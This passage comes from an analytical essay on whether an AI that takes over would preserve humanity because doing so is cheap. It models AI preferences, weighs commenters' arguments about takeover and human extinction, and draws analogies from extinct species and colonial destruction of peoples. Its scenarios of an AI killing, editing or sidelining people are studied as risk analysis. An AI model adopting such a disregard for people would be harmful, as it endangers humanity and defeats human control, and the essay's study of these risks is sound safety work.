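and *R* has dropped out. If *s* is a millionth, the AI has 10,000 galaxies to give away. It can support up to 1,000 claimants at ten galaxies each. If it could reach ten times as many galaxies, the budget and the price would both be ten times larger and the answer would be the same.

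This kind of caring is common among people, or at least among groups of them. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, and thought most societies would pay much more than that for many miscellaneous goals, such as protecting the environment. By the same estimate, a billionth is $100,000 a year and a millionth is $100 million.

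Nobody knows how many claimants there would be. In one satirical comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a future "GPT-100" refuses to spare the Earth because all the GPT-99s would then want an Earth too, followed by the GPT-98s. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. If an AI split its whole budget equally among more than a billion causes like human survival, each would get less than a billionth, which would not be enough to preserve humanity.

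The competition is less severe than this suggests, because the same action could satisfy many claimants. An AI that delayed its expansion to leave the Earth intact for humans would also leave it intact for whales, chimpanzees and nematodes, without further delay. A commenter warned Greenblatt that concern for animals would make preservation take far more resources. That was right about an evacuation, in which the AI would have to take whole ecosystems apart and house them, but it is hard to see why it would be true of leaving the planet alone. Previous generations of AI are a better example of rivals, because satisfying each would require something separate.

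A claimant whose share is too small for one kind of survival might get another that takes fewer resources. With 10,000 claimants, humans would receive 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's resources, a tenth of what keeping Earth intact is assumed to take. On Ord's figures, that would cover half a year's delay, and Greenblatt guesses that moving everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month. Uploading humans, at 10⁻¹² of the AI's resources, would remain possible with up to a million claimants.

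A constraint, unlike either kind of caring, is a rule that the agent keeps without weighing it against gains elsewhere, such as a rule against killing. The AI first rules out every plan that breaks the rule and then picks the best of what is left. If the rule has no limit, the AI gives up ten galaxies, or ten million, to keep it. If the rule gives way only when keeping it means giving up more than, say, 1,000 galaxies, the AI still gives up ten. Greenblatt seems to have something like this in mind when he says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

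A rule against killing leaves out much of what preserving humanity requires. It would stop the AI from boiling the oceans while people still lived on Earth, provided that the AI counted deaths it foresaw but did not intend. If it counted only intended deaths, the rule would not cover the standard extinction scenario, in which people die as a by-product of industry. The rule also would not require the AI to help anyone. After a takeover, people might depend on the AI for power, medicine and food, yet it could follow the rule and do nothing about a plague or an asteroid. It could also prevent all further births without killing anyone, and the last human would die of old age about a century later. Keeping people alive for long would also take some positive concern, though perhaps very little, since upkeep needs so much less than the ten galaxies the AI has already given up.

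Whichever form the motive takes, if it is strong enough to make an AI give up a lot to preserve humanity, it is strong enough to make it give up less. John Clark Levin makes a similar argument against Greenblatt. For people to survive a takeover and then die from industrial expansion, the AI would need to care just enough to choose a nonlethal takeover, but too little to mind killing billions of people afterwards. Levin calls this a "Goldilocks-level" preference, and thinks the nonlethal takeover would probably require the greater sacrifice. If it does, no level of preference fits, because an AI that made the greater sacrifice to avoid killing people would also make the smaller one. The combination makes sense only if the AI had some other reason to avoid killing at first, and Greenblatt mentions that it might want human allies for a while.

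### Apples and peaches

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 20 percent that an AI would have a small motive to preserve humanity but that the motive would not be enough. A critic in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* said he had this backwards. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time or filling 1 percent of the pantry with them. They would rather have an apple than nothing, but that preference doesn't affect what they buy when peaches are available. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical universe without them, and never act on the preference, because the alternative to preserving humans is several more galaxies of whatever it likes best.

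The critic thought Greenblatt was assuming, without saying so, either that the AI's other desires have diminishing returns, so that an extra galaxy hardly matters to it, or that it likes variety, like a shopper who doesn't want peaches every week. Even a shopper who likes variety might not buy apples if they were only his tenth-favorite fruit.

Greenblatt answered that he assumed neither. A small motivation, as he meant it, was caring enough to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call what the critic described a slight preference, and he agreed that the scale of the universe could outweigh it. An AI that cared in the way he had in mind would give up small amounts of resources at the margin of the decisions it actually faces, and would keep doing so after learning that it has far more resources than it expected.

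This reply is consistent, but if the words mean "enough caring to pay a billionth", then it is true by definition that a small motive suffices to pay a billionth, at least when nothing stronger interferes. The conclusion now depends on whether an AI would have a motive of that kind. The low cost of preservation was supposed to make the conclusion easy to reach, but it does not bear directly on that question. Another commenter made nearly the same complaint, arguing that it may be reasonable to expect a fair amount of caring on average, because so little is needed, but that this does not establish a better-than-even chance that the AI cares in the way required.

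It is possible to say more exactly what is at stake between them. Let *u*(*x*) be the value that the AI gets from spending *x* galaxies on everything except humans, and let *b* be the value it places on human survival. It spares humanity if *b* is greater than *u*(*R*) − *u*(*R* − *cR*). When *c* is tiny this is very nearly

*b* > *cR* × *u*′(*R*)

where *u*′(*R*) is the value of one more galaxy to an AI that already has *R* of them. The table works this out for four simple forms of *u*, with *c* = 10⁻⁹ and *R* = 10¹⁰ as before.

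| Value of *x* galaxies | Survival must be worth more than | In the example | Effect of growing richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *cR* | 10 | Less willing to pay |
| √*x* | *c*√*R*/2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Less willing to pay |
| ln *x* | *c* | 10⁻⁹ | None |
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | About *c*/*R* | 10⁻¹⁹ | More willing to pay |

The units do not match exactly from row to row, but all four AIs value an extra galaxy at between a quarter and one unit when they have only one, so the comparison is roughly fair. The first AI has to value humanity above ten galaxies. The square-root AI has to value it at only a small fraction of its first galaxy. The last AI can never get more than one unit of value from galaxies, so a preference of one part in ten billion billion would be enough. Giving up the same resources might therefore require an enormous motive or one almost too small to describe, depending on how quickly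 extra galaxies lose value to the AI as it gains more.

The critic's argument requires an AI that values resources as in the first row, or close to it, and judges its options only by the final arrangement of the universe. If both assumptions hold, he is right that the AI would not give up even a small share of its resources to preserve humanity. Greenblatt needs one of them to be false. He describes an AI that gives up the same fraction of its resources at any level of wealth, which matches the logarithmic row. Such an AI does have diminishing returns, although he says he does not assume them. But his argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns, because he also thinks an AI might care about more than the final arrangement of matter. An AI that kept a rule against killing, or respected what existing people want, could value galaxies exactly as in the first row and still give up ten of them.

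The two could not agree on which of these is more natural in a machine. The critic thought that relative caring makes sense for humans, and for minds in which several subagents bargain over decisions, but fits poorly with generic agents produced by reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards successful behavior. A second commenter said that caring about resources in fractions such as billionths is a human blindness to scale, and that a superintelligence with the same blindness would lose much of its general ability. This second claim seems too strong. An AI could calculate the value of a galaxy correctly and still want each additional one less, or refuse to kill for one, because its goals can differ without its reasoning getting worse. The critic's claim is harder to judge, and Greenblatt said only that he did not find it obvious that advanced minds would value resources in a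 nearly linear way.

The critic also worried about long plans. Suppose an AI chooses randomly among options, and the probability of each option rises exponentially with how much the AI values it. Asked once whether to use a galaxy's worth of resources to preserve Earth, it might say yes one time in ten. If the plan takes ten steps, and at each step the AI has the same one in ten chance of continuing rather than switching to something it likes more, the chance that it finishes is one in ten billion. This is a toy model, and it doesn't apply to an AI that sticks to its decisions. But it suggests that an AI's quick answer about what it would choose may be a poor guide to what it would do over the course of an industrial expansion.

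### Other plans for people and the Earth

If a tiny motive can decide what happens to humanity, it could be a motive to do something other than leave humanity alone. The critic listed several things that an AI might slightly prefer to do with the Earth, such as making it beautiful, saving its ecosystems, filling it with intelligent life or making it as law-abiding as possible. Some versions of each preference would lead the AI to kill everybody.

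Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep humans alive while giving up little, even if it destroyed the Earth. This reply works well when the AI wants the planet for something else. An AI with a slight wish to remake the Earth and a slight wish to keep people alive can move the people into shelters first and satisfy both. Its wish to keep them alive then has to outweigh only the delay the shelters cause, not the value of remaking the Earth.

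The argument that a small motive is enough is weaker when the AI's competing plans involve changing the people themselves. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one of millions or billions of preferences, and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. By the figures above, that could be enough. They object, as Soares had to Christiano, that the AI's other preferences would distort this one and it would want to edit the people it preserved.

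If an AI also values editing people, the fact that preserving them takes few resources does not settle what it will do. Suppose it values leaving people as they are at *b* and editing them at *w*, and both take about the same resources. It will edit them if *w* is larger than *b*, however many or few resources that takes. It might avoid the conflict by editing copies and leaving the originals alone, since copying people also takes few resources. That would satisfy an AI that merely wanted edited humans to exist, but not one that disliked having unedited humans around.

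An AI's small motive to keep humans around would protect living people only if no imitation could satisfy it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared this to wanting a pet and settling for a plush toy, and thought that many human desires accept fakes. An AI that liked having humans around might find that an imitation served just as well, and it would then need another reason to spend the extra resources that real humans require. Not every desire is like that, since people who love their friends do not want convincing replicas of them.

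## Which species were lost although saving them would have been cheap?

Humans have long had something like the power over other species that a superintelligence would have over humans. A species was cheap to save if saving it would have taken a tiny share of the stronger party's resources, and many such species have died out. Sometimes hardly anyone with power wanted the species to survive. In other cases, a government promised to protect it but acted late or not at all. These cases matter more for the small-motive version of the argument, because some motive to save the species already existed.

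### Animals that few powerful people valued

Steller's sea cow, a kelp-eating relative of the manatee that grew to about eight meters, lived around two uninhabited islands east of Kamchatka. The naturalist Georg Steller described it after his ship ran aground there in 1741. Russian fur hunters followed and ate sea cows while they collected otter skins. In 1755, after the animals had disappeared from one of the islands, a mining engineer, Yakovlev, asked the authorities in Kamchatka to restrict the hunt. By 1768, according to the Natural History Museum's *The baiji*, humans had driven the species to extinction. A ban would have cost the Russian treasury very little, but officials would have had to enforce it in a place that only the hunters visited, and the hunters would have needed other food for the winter.

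Sailors and feather traders had killed most great auks, flightless seabirds of the North Atlantic, by 1800. As the birds became rarer, museums and private collectors paid rising prices for their skins and eggs, which made it worth a special voyage to hunt the few that remained. In June 1844, fishermen working for a dealer landed on Eldey, a rock off Iceland, and killed the last breeding pair on record. If the pair had been left alone, the buyers would have given up one purchase. The collectors cared more about great auks than most Europeans did, but they were satisfied with stuffed ones.

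In 1857, when North America still had billions of passenger pigeons, a committee of the Ohio Senate considered a bill to protect them and concluded that they were too abundant to need it. Professional hunters used the telegraph to find nesting flocks and the railroads to ship the meat, and the last known pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Saving the wild flocks probably would not have been cheap. Game wardens would have cost a state little, but the flocks needed huge forests, ate farmers' grain and supported a large trade in meat. A captive flock would have been affordable, and a few people kept one, but the birds bred poorly and died out.

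No prices from the time are available for any of these cases, so saying the species would have been cheap to save is a judgment about how little the hunts mattered to a national economy.

### Governments that acted too late

Tasmanian farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial, for attacks on sheep. Between 1888 and 1909, Tasmania's government paid a bounty of £1 for each adult killed, and it made more than 2,000 payments. An advisory committee recommended a reserve in 1928, but the government did not legally protect the animal until July 10, 1936, 59 days before the last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo. Ending the bounty sooner would have saved the government money, although farmers would have expected to lose more sheep.

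The proposals to save the baiji, or Yangtze river dolphin, and their costs are much better documented. There were about 400 baiji in 1980, and surveyors counted only 13 between 1997 and 1999, according to *Yangtze River Dolphin (Baiji)* by the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Cetacean Specialist Group. China had set up reserves and banned harmful fishing methods, but it could not or did not enforce the rules. In *Too late for the baiji* (EDGE of Existence, 2007), the zoologist Samuel Turvey writes that during a six-week survey of the river he took part in in 2006, fishermen using rolling hooks would stop to sell the team fish. China had banned rolling hooks two decades earlier because they killed baiji. Turvey adds that there seemed to be as much fishing inside the baiji reserves as outside them.

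Conservationists argued for years over whether to move the dolphins to Tian'e-Zhou, a lake 21 kilometers long that had once been part of the river, or to protect them where they were. According to *Semi-natural reserves*, a Chinese scientist recalled a 1995 search in which 70 people in 22 boats saw four or five baiji and caught none. An international group finally published a detailed rescue plan in 2006. *Last chance for China's dolphin* (Black, 2006) reported that the first year would cost between $365,000 and $545,000 for boats, helicopters, holding pens and vets. China's GDP that year was about $2.75 trillion, so the first year's cost was between one and two ten-millionths of it.

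Looking after the animals once they were in the lake would have cost even less. The reserve already housed about 30 finless porpoises, and its head told the Beijing Review (2007) that running it cost at least 100,000 yuan a year, about five billionths of China's GDP at the time.

Turvey spent much of two years trying to raise money for the plan, but found it almost impossible to get any major conservation organization to offer more than another meeting. The survey then found no baiji. Full funding in 2006 would probably have made no difference, since the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group thinks the species disappeared during the fundraising. An earlier rescue would have had a better chance. Barbara Taylor, a scientist on the survey, says in Discover's *Is the Yangtze River Dolphin Gone Forever* that such a rescue has to begin while hundreds of animals remain, and that there was "a really good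 chance" of saving the baiji. The published price is for a rescue in 2006, but the reserve's running costs suggest that a rescue in the 1980s would not have been expensive either.

### Three Australian extinctions

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian island in the Indian Ocean that is mostly national park. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces the bat's last years from documents and interviews. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline. The federal government listed the bat as endangered in 2001 and monitored it intensively from 2004. In 2006 the government's scientific committee advised the environment minister that "radical conservation action may be required", possibly including captive breeding, and scientists who monitored the bat urged the minister to capture the remaining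 animals immediately.

By January 2009 perhaps 20 Christmas Island pipistrelles were left, and researchers predicted that the species would be extinct by June without an emergency capture. The minister recommended a trial on a similar bat first and set up an expert group. People had already known how to keep pipistrelles in captivity for 40 years. The Australasian Bat Society made its warning public in June, as reported in Mongabay's *Extinction of Christmas Island pipistrelle bat predicted in less than six months* (2009). On June 28 the expert group recommended capture "as soon as practicable", and the government agreed on July 1. Eight scientists and a group of volunteers then spent four weeks on the island without catching a bat, according to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*. The monitoring equipment recorded the last call on August 26.

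Martin and colleagues count a delay of at least three years from the first recommendation. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the first appeal for captive breeding to 2008 and the formal one to January 2009, which makes the government's delay much shorter. They are unsure whether even that appeal came in time. They also criticize the 2004 recovery plan for omitting captive breeding even as a last resort. Lindy Lumsden, who co-wrote the plan, later became the bat's leading advocate, so the omission seems to have come from optimism rather than indifference.

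Nobody has published what the government spent on the pipistrelle. In 2008 its main environmental grant program rejected an application to find out what was killing the bats. Parks Australia did some research, but much of the money came by chance, as compensation for habitat lost when the government built a refugee detention center on the island.

The Bramble Cay melomys was a small rodent that lived only on an uninhabited five-hectare island in the Torres Strait, no more than three meters above the sea. It numbered several hundred in the late 1970s and about 90 in 1998, and a 2004 survey recorded only 12. Storm surges probably caused its extinction, and the obvious precaution was to keep some animals elsewhere. But Queensland's environment department, or one or two people in it, would not accept any recovery plan that included captive breeding, and the federal department gave way. Woinarski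 and colleagues found no record of any work to conserve the melomys, and think the government's only spending on it paid for writing the plan. In 2013 a federal program rejected an application for the first substantial study of the animal, though the study would probably have been too late, since the last sighting was in 2009.

In 2006 the environment department employee who knew most about the decline of the Christmas Island forest skink tried to nominate the lizard for legal protection, but a superior told them not to. The government did not list the species until January 2014, four months before the last of three captive females died. The skink might have survived if the nomination had gone ahead.

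Australian law at the time did not commit the government to preventing avoidable extinctions, and failing to prevent one was not an offense. No official inquiry followed any of the three extinctions. Martin and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe a similar case in Hawaii involving a forest bird called the po'ouli. The field staff who knew the bird best could not make decisions, and by the time the agency in charge chose to capture the remaining birds, only three were left. By contrast, under the same Australian government, work to enlarge the captive flock of orange-bellied parrots began within a day of their recovery team's decision in 2010.

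*The estimated cost of preventing extinction and progressing recovery* (Ward, Possingham and colleagues, 2025) suggests what a timely rescue might have cost. It estimates that 29 of Australia's priority species need emergency actions, such as captive breeding or a move to a safer place, to avoid extinction. These actions would cost 14 million Australian dollars (AUD) a year. That is about AUD 480,000 per species, or two ten-millionths of Australia's GDP for each. *Meeting the Aichi targets*, which covers species that live at only one site, gives a median of $0.58 million a year for mammals, or about three ten-millionths of Australia's GDP.

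| Species | What a rescue needed | Cost | Share of national GDP | Who asked for action | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baiji | A breeding group in an oxbow lake | $365,000–545,000 for the first year | 1–2 × 10⁻⁷ | Chinese and foreign zoologists, for years before 2006 | Passed laws and set up reserves, but enforced the rules poorly |
| Christmas Island pipistrelle | A captive colony | About AUD 480,000 a year, from the average for other species | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Scientists from 2006 or 2008; the Australasian Bat Society | Approved capture eight weeks before the last recorded call |
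| Bramble Cay melomys | A captive colony or a second island | As for the pipistrelle | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Researchers, in a grant application in 2013 | Approved a plan without captive breeding and did not carry it out |
| Christmas Island forest skink | Early legal protection and a captive colony | As for the pipistrelle | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | The environment department's own expert, in 2006 | Listed the species four months before it died out |

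These shares are about 100 to 300 times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as his ceiling for keeping the Earth intact. A defender of the argument from low cost could therefore say that an AI would face a much easier choice. But price probably didn't decide the pipistrelle's case. The trial on another bat and the expert group also cost money, and the government eventually approved the rescue, when it had become harder. The government valued the bat enough to list it, monitor it and try to catch it, but nobody with authority ordered the one action that might have worked before July 2009.

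### The price of saving every threatened species

Many other threatened species needed the same money. McCarthy and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, made the best-known estimate of the cost of helping all of them. They asked experts on 211 threatened bird species what it would cost to move each bird into the next safer Red List category within ten years, and used the answers to model the cost for 1,115 species. The total was between $0.875 billion and $1.23 billion a year. The lower figure accounts for actions that can help several species at once, such as protecting a forest.

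They used two ratios to extend the estimate from birds to all threatened species. Birds made up 7.65 percent of threatened species, so there were about 12 other species for each bird species. Data from New Zealand suggested that a bird species cost 4.2 times as much to protect as a typical species of another kind. The other species together would then cost 12/4.2, or about 2.9 times, as much as the birds, for a total of $3.41 billion to $4.76 billion a year. The upper figure was about 0.006 percent of world GDP in 2012.

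More recent estimates are far higher. Ward and colleagues calculate that preventing the extinction of 99 Australian species would cost AUD 15.6 billion a year for 30 years. At the exchange rate they use, that is about $10 billion a year, more than twice McCarthy and colleagues' estimate for improving the status of every threatened species in the world. Ward and colleagues call the amount comparable to 1 percent of Australia's GDP, but it is 0.6 percent of the GDP figure they give, AUD 2.55 trillion.

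Much of the difference comes from what the two estimates include. Ward and colleagues set a minimum area for each species in which its main threats must be managed, totaling 270,000 square kilometers. More than half of the money would go to restoring habitat. An earlier estimate for some 2,000 Australian species was only AUD 2.1 billion a year, but it left out large-scale restoration and the widespread control of invasive species. The emergency actions account for less than a thousandth of the AUD 15.6 billion. Keeping a species in existence is vastly cheaper than keeping its habitat in good order, just as Greenblatt's uploads are vastly cheaper than an intact Earth.

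Ward and colleagues also cite a newer global figure of $722 billion to $967 billion a year, and present it as an update of the 2012 estimate. The same range appears in a 2020 estimate of what the world needs to spend on biodiversity as a whole, including changes to farming and fishing, so it probably covers much more than saving threatened species.

### How a large budget can miss most species

*Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* cites an estimate that the world was spending about $21.5 billion a year on major conservation programs by the late 2000s. Figures from McCarthy and colleagues imply about 14,600 threatened species, so an equal share would have been nearly $1.5 million each. The median threatened bird needed $0.848 million, so on paper there was enough money for every species.

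Yet half of the birds in the sample received $65,000 a year or less, while one received $15.2 million. Only seven of the 211 had more than 90 percent of what the experts thought necessary. Most of the $21.5 billion went to programs such as managing protected areas, which help a species only if it lives there and a reserve can solve its main problem. The pipistrelle lived in a national park, but the park could not protect it from the introduced predators that probably wiped it out.

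Much less money goes to particular species. Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analyzed nearly 15,000 projects funded by 37 governments and nongovernmental organizations. The projects received $1.93 billion over 25 years, or about $77 million a year. *Who Gets the Lion's Share* (2025), the University of Hong Kong's account of the research, compares that annual figure to 0.3 percent of NASA's budget. If $77 million were spread evenly over 14,600 species, each would get $5,300, which would save almost none of them. The same money would pay for about 90 bird species with average needs. Funders therefore have a good reason to concentrate their money on fewer species.

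Conservation funders mostly put their money into large, familiar animals. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, 82.9 percent of the money went to vertebrates. Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, 'Charismatic' Vertebrates* reports that seven species of marine turtle received 87 percent of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened. Nearly a third of the funding went to species that were not threatened, and almost 94 percent of threatened species got nothing. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* finds that the European Union's LIFE program invested 468 times as much per known vertebrate species as per known invertebrate species.

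*Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* finds that conservation work is clearly insufficient or absent for 58 percent of threatened land species. It warns that the databases may not include some of the work, so some of the apparent neglect may reflect incomplete records.

The earlier test for budget-share caring, *s*/*N* ≥ *c*, assumed an even split. Conservation budgets follow a different rule. If a species receives a fraction *w* of the budget, it gets enough only if

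*ws* ≥ *c*

and *w* can be zero for most claimants however large *s* is. A society can then care about nature, spend billions on it and still leave out an animal that needs half a million dollars. Doubling the budget may not help that animal either, if the additional money goes to more turtles.

Many losses also happen without anyone deciding against a species. *Too late for the baiji* notes that while conservationists endlessly debated the dolphin's fate, the Chinese paddlefish, which lived in the same river and could grow to more than seven meters, slipped toward extinction unnoticed. Christmas Island has 200 invertebrate species that live nowhere else, and nobody has reported 49 of them for at least a century, according to *This is the way the world ends*. Many of these 49 must be extinct, but none has been formally recognized as extinct. In *Reading the black book*, Woinarski, Braby and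 colleagues count 100 Australian species lost since 1788, but their count comes from official lists, which can include only the extinctions that somebody noticed.

### Who bears the cost?

The cost of saving a species usually means what a government or charity would spend, which can be a small part of what people would give up. *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* estimates that protecting enough land for the world's threatened birds, mammals and amphibians would mean forgoing about $42.5 billion a year in farming value. That is about nine times McCarthy and colleagues' upper estimate for helping every threatened species. McCarthy and colleagues separately estimated that protecting the most important sites for birds would cost $65.1 billion a year, including $50.7 billion to buy land or compensate its users. These costs are small next to the world economy,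 but they would fall mainly on people who farm or own the land, unless someone compensated them.

The baiji's reserve had this difficulty on a small scale. Its 30 porpoises ate almost 100,000 kilograms of fish a year, which local fishermen wanted, and the reserve earned a third of its budget from fishing. An official there told the Beijing Review that the agricultural departments in charge of protecting aquatic animals wanted more production. The rescue in the lake was cheap, but saving the dolphin in the river would have been a much larger undertaking, because China would have had to restrict fishing, shipping, dredging and pollution on one of its main waterways.

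Similar doubts apply to the sea cow, the passenger pigeon and the thylacine, since hunters or farmers stood to lose from protection even where the state did not. They hardly apply to the pipistrelle and the melomys, because keeping a few cages of bats or rodents would not have taken land, fish or income from anyone. Phosphate miners had cleared about a quarter of Christmas Island, where the pipistrelle lived, but Woinarski and colleagues think it unlikely that this was decisive, and nobody profited from the deaths of the last bats.

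## Which peoples were destroyed although sparing them would have been cheap?

Powerful societies have also destroyed peoples they could easily have spared. These cases are a harder test than the lost species of the argument that a powerful AI would probably preserve humanity because doing so would take few resources. The victims could say what they wanted, and many people in the stronger society thought that killing them was wrong. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, compares humanity's position to that of Aboriginal Australians, whose values British settlers treated as negligible. The comparison leaves out the government in London, whose professed concern for Aboriginal people makes Australia relevant to the small-motive version of the argument.

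Sparing a people usually meant leaving them land. Land that mattered little to an empire could still be worth a great deal to the settlers who took it. Historians can rarely separate the causes of death completely, because a family that lost its hunting grounds went hungry and died more easily of disease.

### California, 1846 to 1873

California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873, according to UCLA's summary of the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide*. Blakemore, writing for History.com, puts Madley's upper estimate of killings at 16,000, about an eighth of the decline. Others died of disease, exposure, starvation and dislocation, according to USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*.

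Forced labor broke up many of the families that survived. *California Indian Servitude under U.S. Rule* cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Heizer that Californians sold about 20,000 Indians or bound them to labor between 1850 and 1863. In 1862 a Mendocino County newspaper reported that captives sold for $30 to $150 and that some kidnappers murdered the adults of a village to get its children.

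The state paid for some of the killing. Its governors called out at least 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,342 people, according to Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. Vigilantes killed more, and the expeditions encouraged them by showing that the state would reward killers. The California Research Bureau's *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians* (2002) reproduces the state's accounts, in which claims for the expeditions of the 1850s total $1,293,179, or nearly $1,000 for each person in Madley's minimum count of 1,342. The federal government repaid part of the money, although its officials thought the militia's pay was exorbitant.

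By early 1852, federal commissioners had negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres, or 7.5 percent of California, for Indians. The state legislature opposed the treaties by 35 votes to 6 in one house and 19 to 4 in the other. One of its committees objected above all to giving Indians exclusive rights to mines that white miners had been free to use. The US Senate rejected the treaties in secret session and kept them out of the public record until 1905.

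The cost of the treaties depends on how the land is priced. In 1848 the United States had paid Mexico $15 million for some 340 million acres, including California, or about 4 cents an acre. At that price the treaty land had cost the country $330,000, a quarter of the militia claims. At $1.25 an acre, the minimum price for federal land, it was worth $9.4 million, or seven times the militia claims. Even the higher figure was only about 0.3 percent of one year's national income. But the men who hoped to mine California's gold could vote, and the mines produced roughly $80 million of it in 1852 alone.

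The treaties would also have needed enforcement. In 1860 a committee of the state legislature investigated killings in Mendocino County, where respectable citizens testified that they killed Indians whenever they lost cattle or horses. Most of the committee refused to call this a war, because the victims did not resist. They asked for federal land and money, and for the state to enforce its own criminal laws. Enforcing those laws would have cost the state little. J. B. Lamar dissented and proposed distributing Indians among settlers as servants. The legislature came closer to his plan, allowing judges that year to bind Indian boys under 14 to service until they were 25. The California State Military Museum's *California and the Indian Wars* reports no known benefit from the inquiry.

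California's Indians were nearly wiped out, although the United States could have spared them cheaply. The case is a poor test of whether a slight preference for sparing a people is enough to save them, because many of the people in charge wanted the Indians gone. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett predicted a "war of extermination" and professed "painful regret" about it, but he had already called out the militia twice. Madley calls such officials "the primary architects of annihilation", as quoted in The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide*. In the notation used earlier, *v* was negative for these officials, and they spent public money on destroying the Indians.

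### Tasmania and Flinders Island

In Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, the British government wanted the Aboriginal people to survive. Sir George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned in 1830 that a policy of extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the government.

Estimates of Tasmania's Aboriginal population when the British arrived in 1803 range from about 3,000 to 15,000, and many historians favor 4,000 to 6,000. Settlers took the open grasslands, which were both the best hunting grounds and the best sheep pasture. In the war that followed, from about 1824 to 1831, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. Most historians think colonists killed at least 600 Aboriginal people, though Keith Windschuttle accepts only about 120 killings. Sealers and settlers also abducted women and children, which reduced births. The role of disease before 1830 is uncertain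 because few colonists recorded it.

In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent some 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. It cost about £30,000, roughly half the colony's annual budget, and captured two people. Arthur then relied on George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the remaining 200 or so to leave for Flinders Island with promises that the government did not keep. The government supplied food, housing and religious instruction there, but the housing and water were poor, and chest infections killed most of the people. Forty-seven were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

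Arthur later told London that it had been a fatal error not to make a treaty at the start. A treaty would have had to keep sheep off some of the grasslands, whereas removal took no pasture from the settlers. A colonial committee recommended removal in 1831 partly because it expected settlers to attack any survivors who stayed.

Tasmania is therefore better evidence than California that wanting to preserve people can fail to save them, even when they are few. The government chose a way to preserve them that took little from anyone powerful, much as Greenblatt imagines an AI moving people into shelters, but carried it out badly. A superintelligence that wanted to keep people healthy would presumably be better at it.

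### The committee of 1837

After Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign, turned to the peoples whose land the British were settling. He made a motion on the subject on July 14, 1835, according to Hansard. The House of Commons appointed a select committee, chaired by Buxton, which issued its main report in 1837. Its members accused Britain of taking land, spreading disease and killing people from Newfoundland to New South Wales.

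The committee also argued that justice would be cheaper than conquest. A war on the Cape Colony's frontier in 1811 had won land that Britain could have bought for "comparatively a trifle", and a more recent war there had cost £241,884. The argument was probably true for the Treasury, which paid for much of the fighting, but settlers got the land.

The committee's concern had less and less effect in Australia. Parliament had already given away land there. In July 1834 the Commons unanimously asked the king to protect native peoples' rights, but a month later Parliament passed an act to found South Australia, whose preamble described the land as "waste and unoccupied". The committee attributed such omissions of native peoples to oversight.

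The reformers hoped for a humane kind of colonization, and few asked the settlers to give land back, according to Edmonds and Laidlaw (2019), in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines*. In August 1838 the Quaker James Backhouse mailed copies of the 1837 report from Cape Town to at least 26 influential people in Australia, including magistrates, clergy and large landholders. Many of the recipients, including Quakers and clergy, later took a great deal of Aboriginal land. Two had close links to the capture and execution of Aboriginal leaders in Western Australia.

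The main practical result was a small protectorate, which the government set up in 1838 in the Port Phillip District, roughly today's Victoria. *The Context*, a history of the protectorate, describes it as an earnest attempt to avoid a repeat of Van Diemen's Land. Robinson became chief protector on £500 a year, with four assistants on £250 each, according to eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate*. The money Britain had spent on the recent Cape war would have paid these salaries, £1,500 a year in total, for 160 years. Public Record Office Victoria's *Chief Protector of Aborigines* shows that each assistant was responsible for a quarter of the district, or about the area of Croatia. He had to travel with Aboriginal groups, learn their languages, set up schools and speak for them in court.

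The protectors could start prosecutions but could seldom win them. Courts in New South Wales, which then included Port Phillip, did not accept evidence from Aboriginal people who could not swear a Christian oath, so a killer was unlikely to be convicted unless a white witness testified. In 1843 the British Parliament let the colonies change this rule, but the New South Wales legislature refused. The protectors also could not keep sheep off the land.

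Pearls and Irritations' *In the 1800s, colonisers attempted to listen to First Nations people* notes that colonists killed dozens of Gamilaraay people at Waterloo Creek and Myall Creek in the first half of 1838. White men testified about Myall Creek, and the government hanged seven of the killers. The hangings showed that the government could enforce the law, but they outraged many settlers, and similar convictions were rare.

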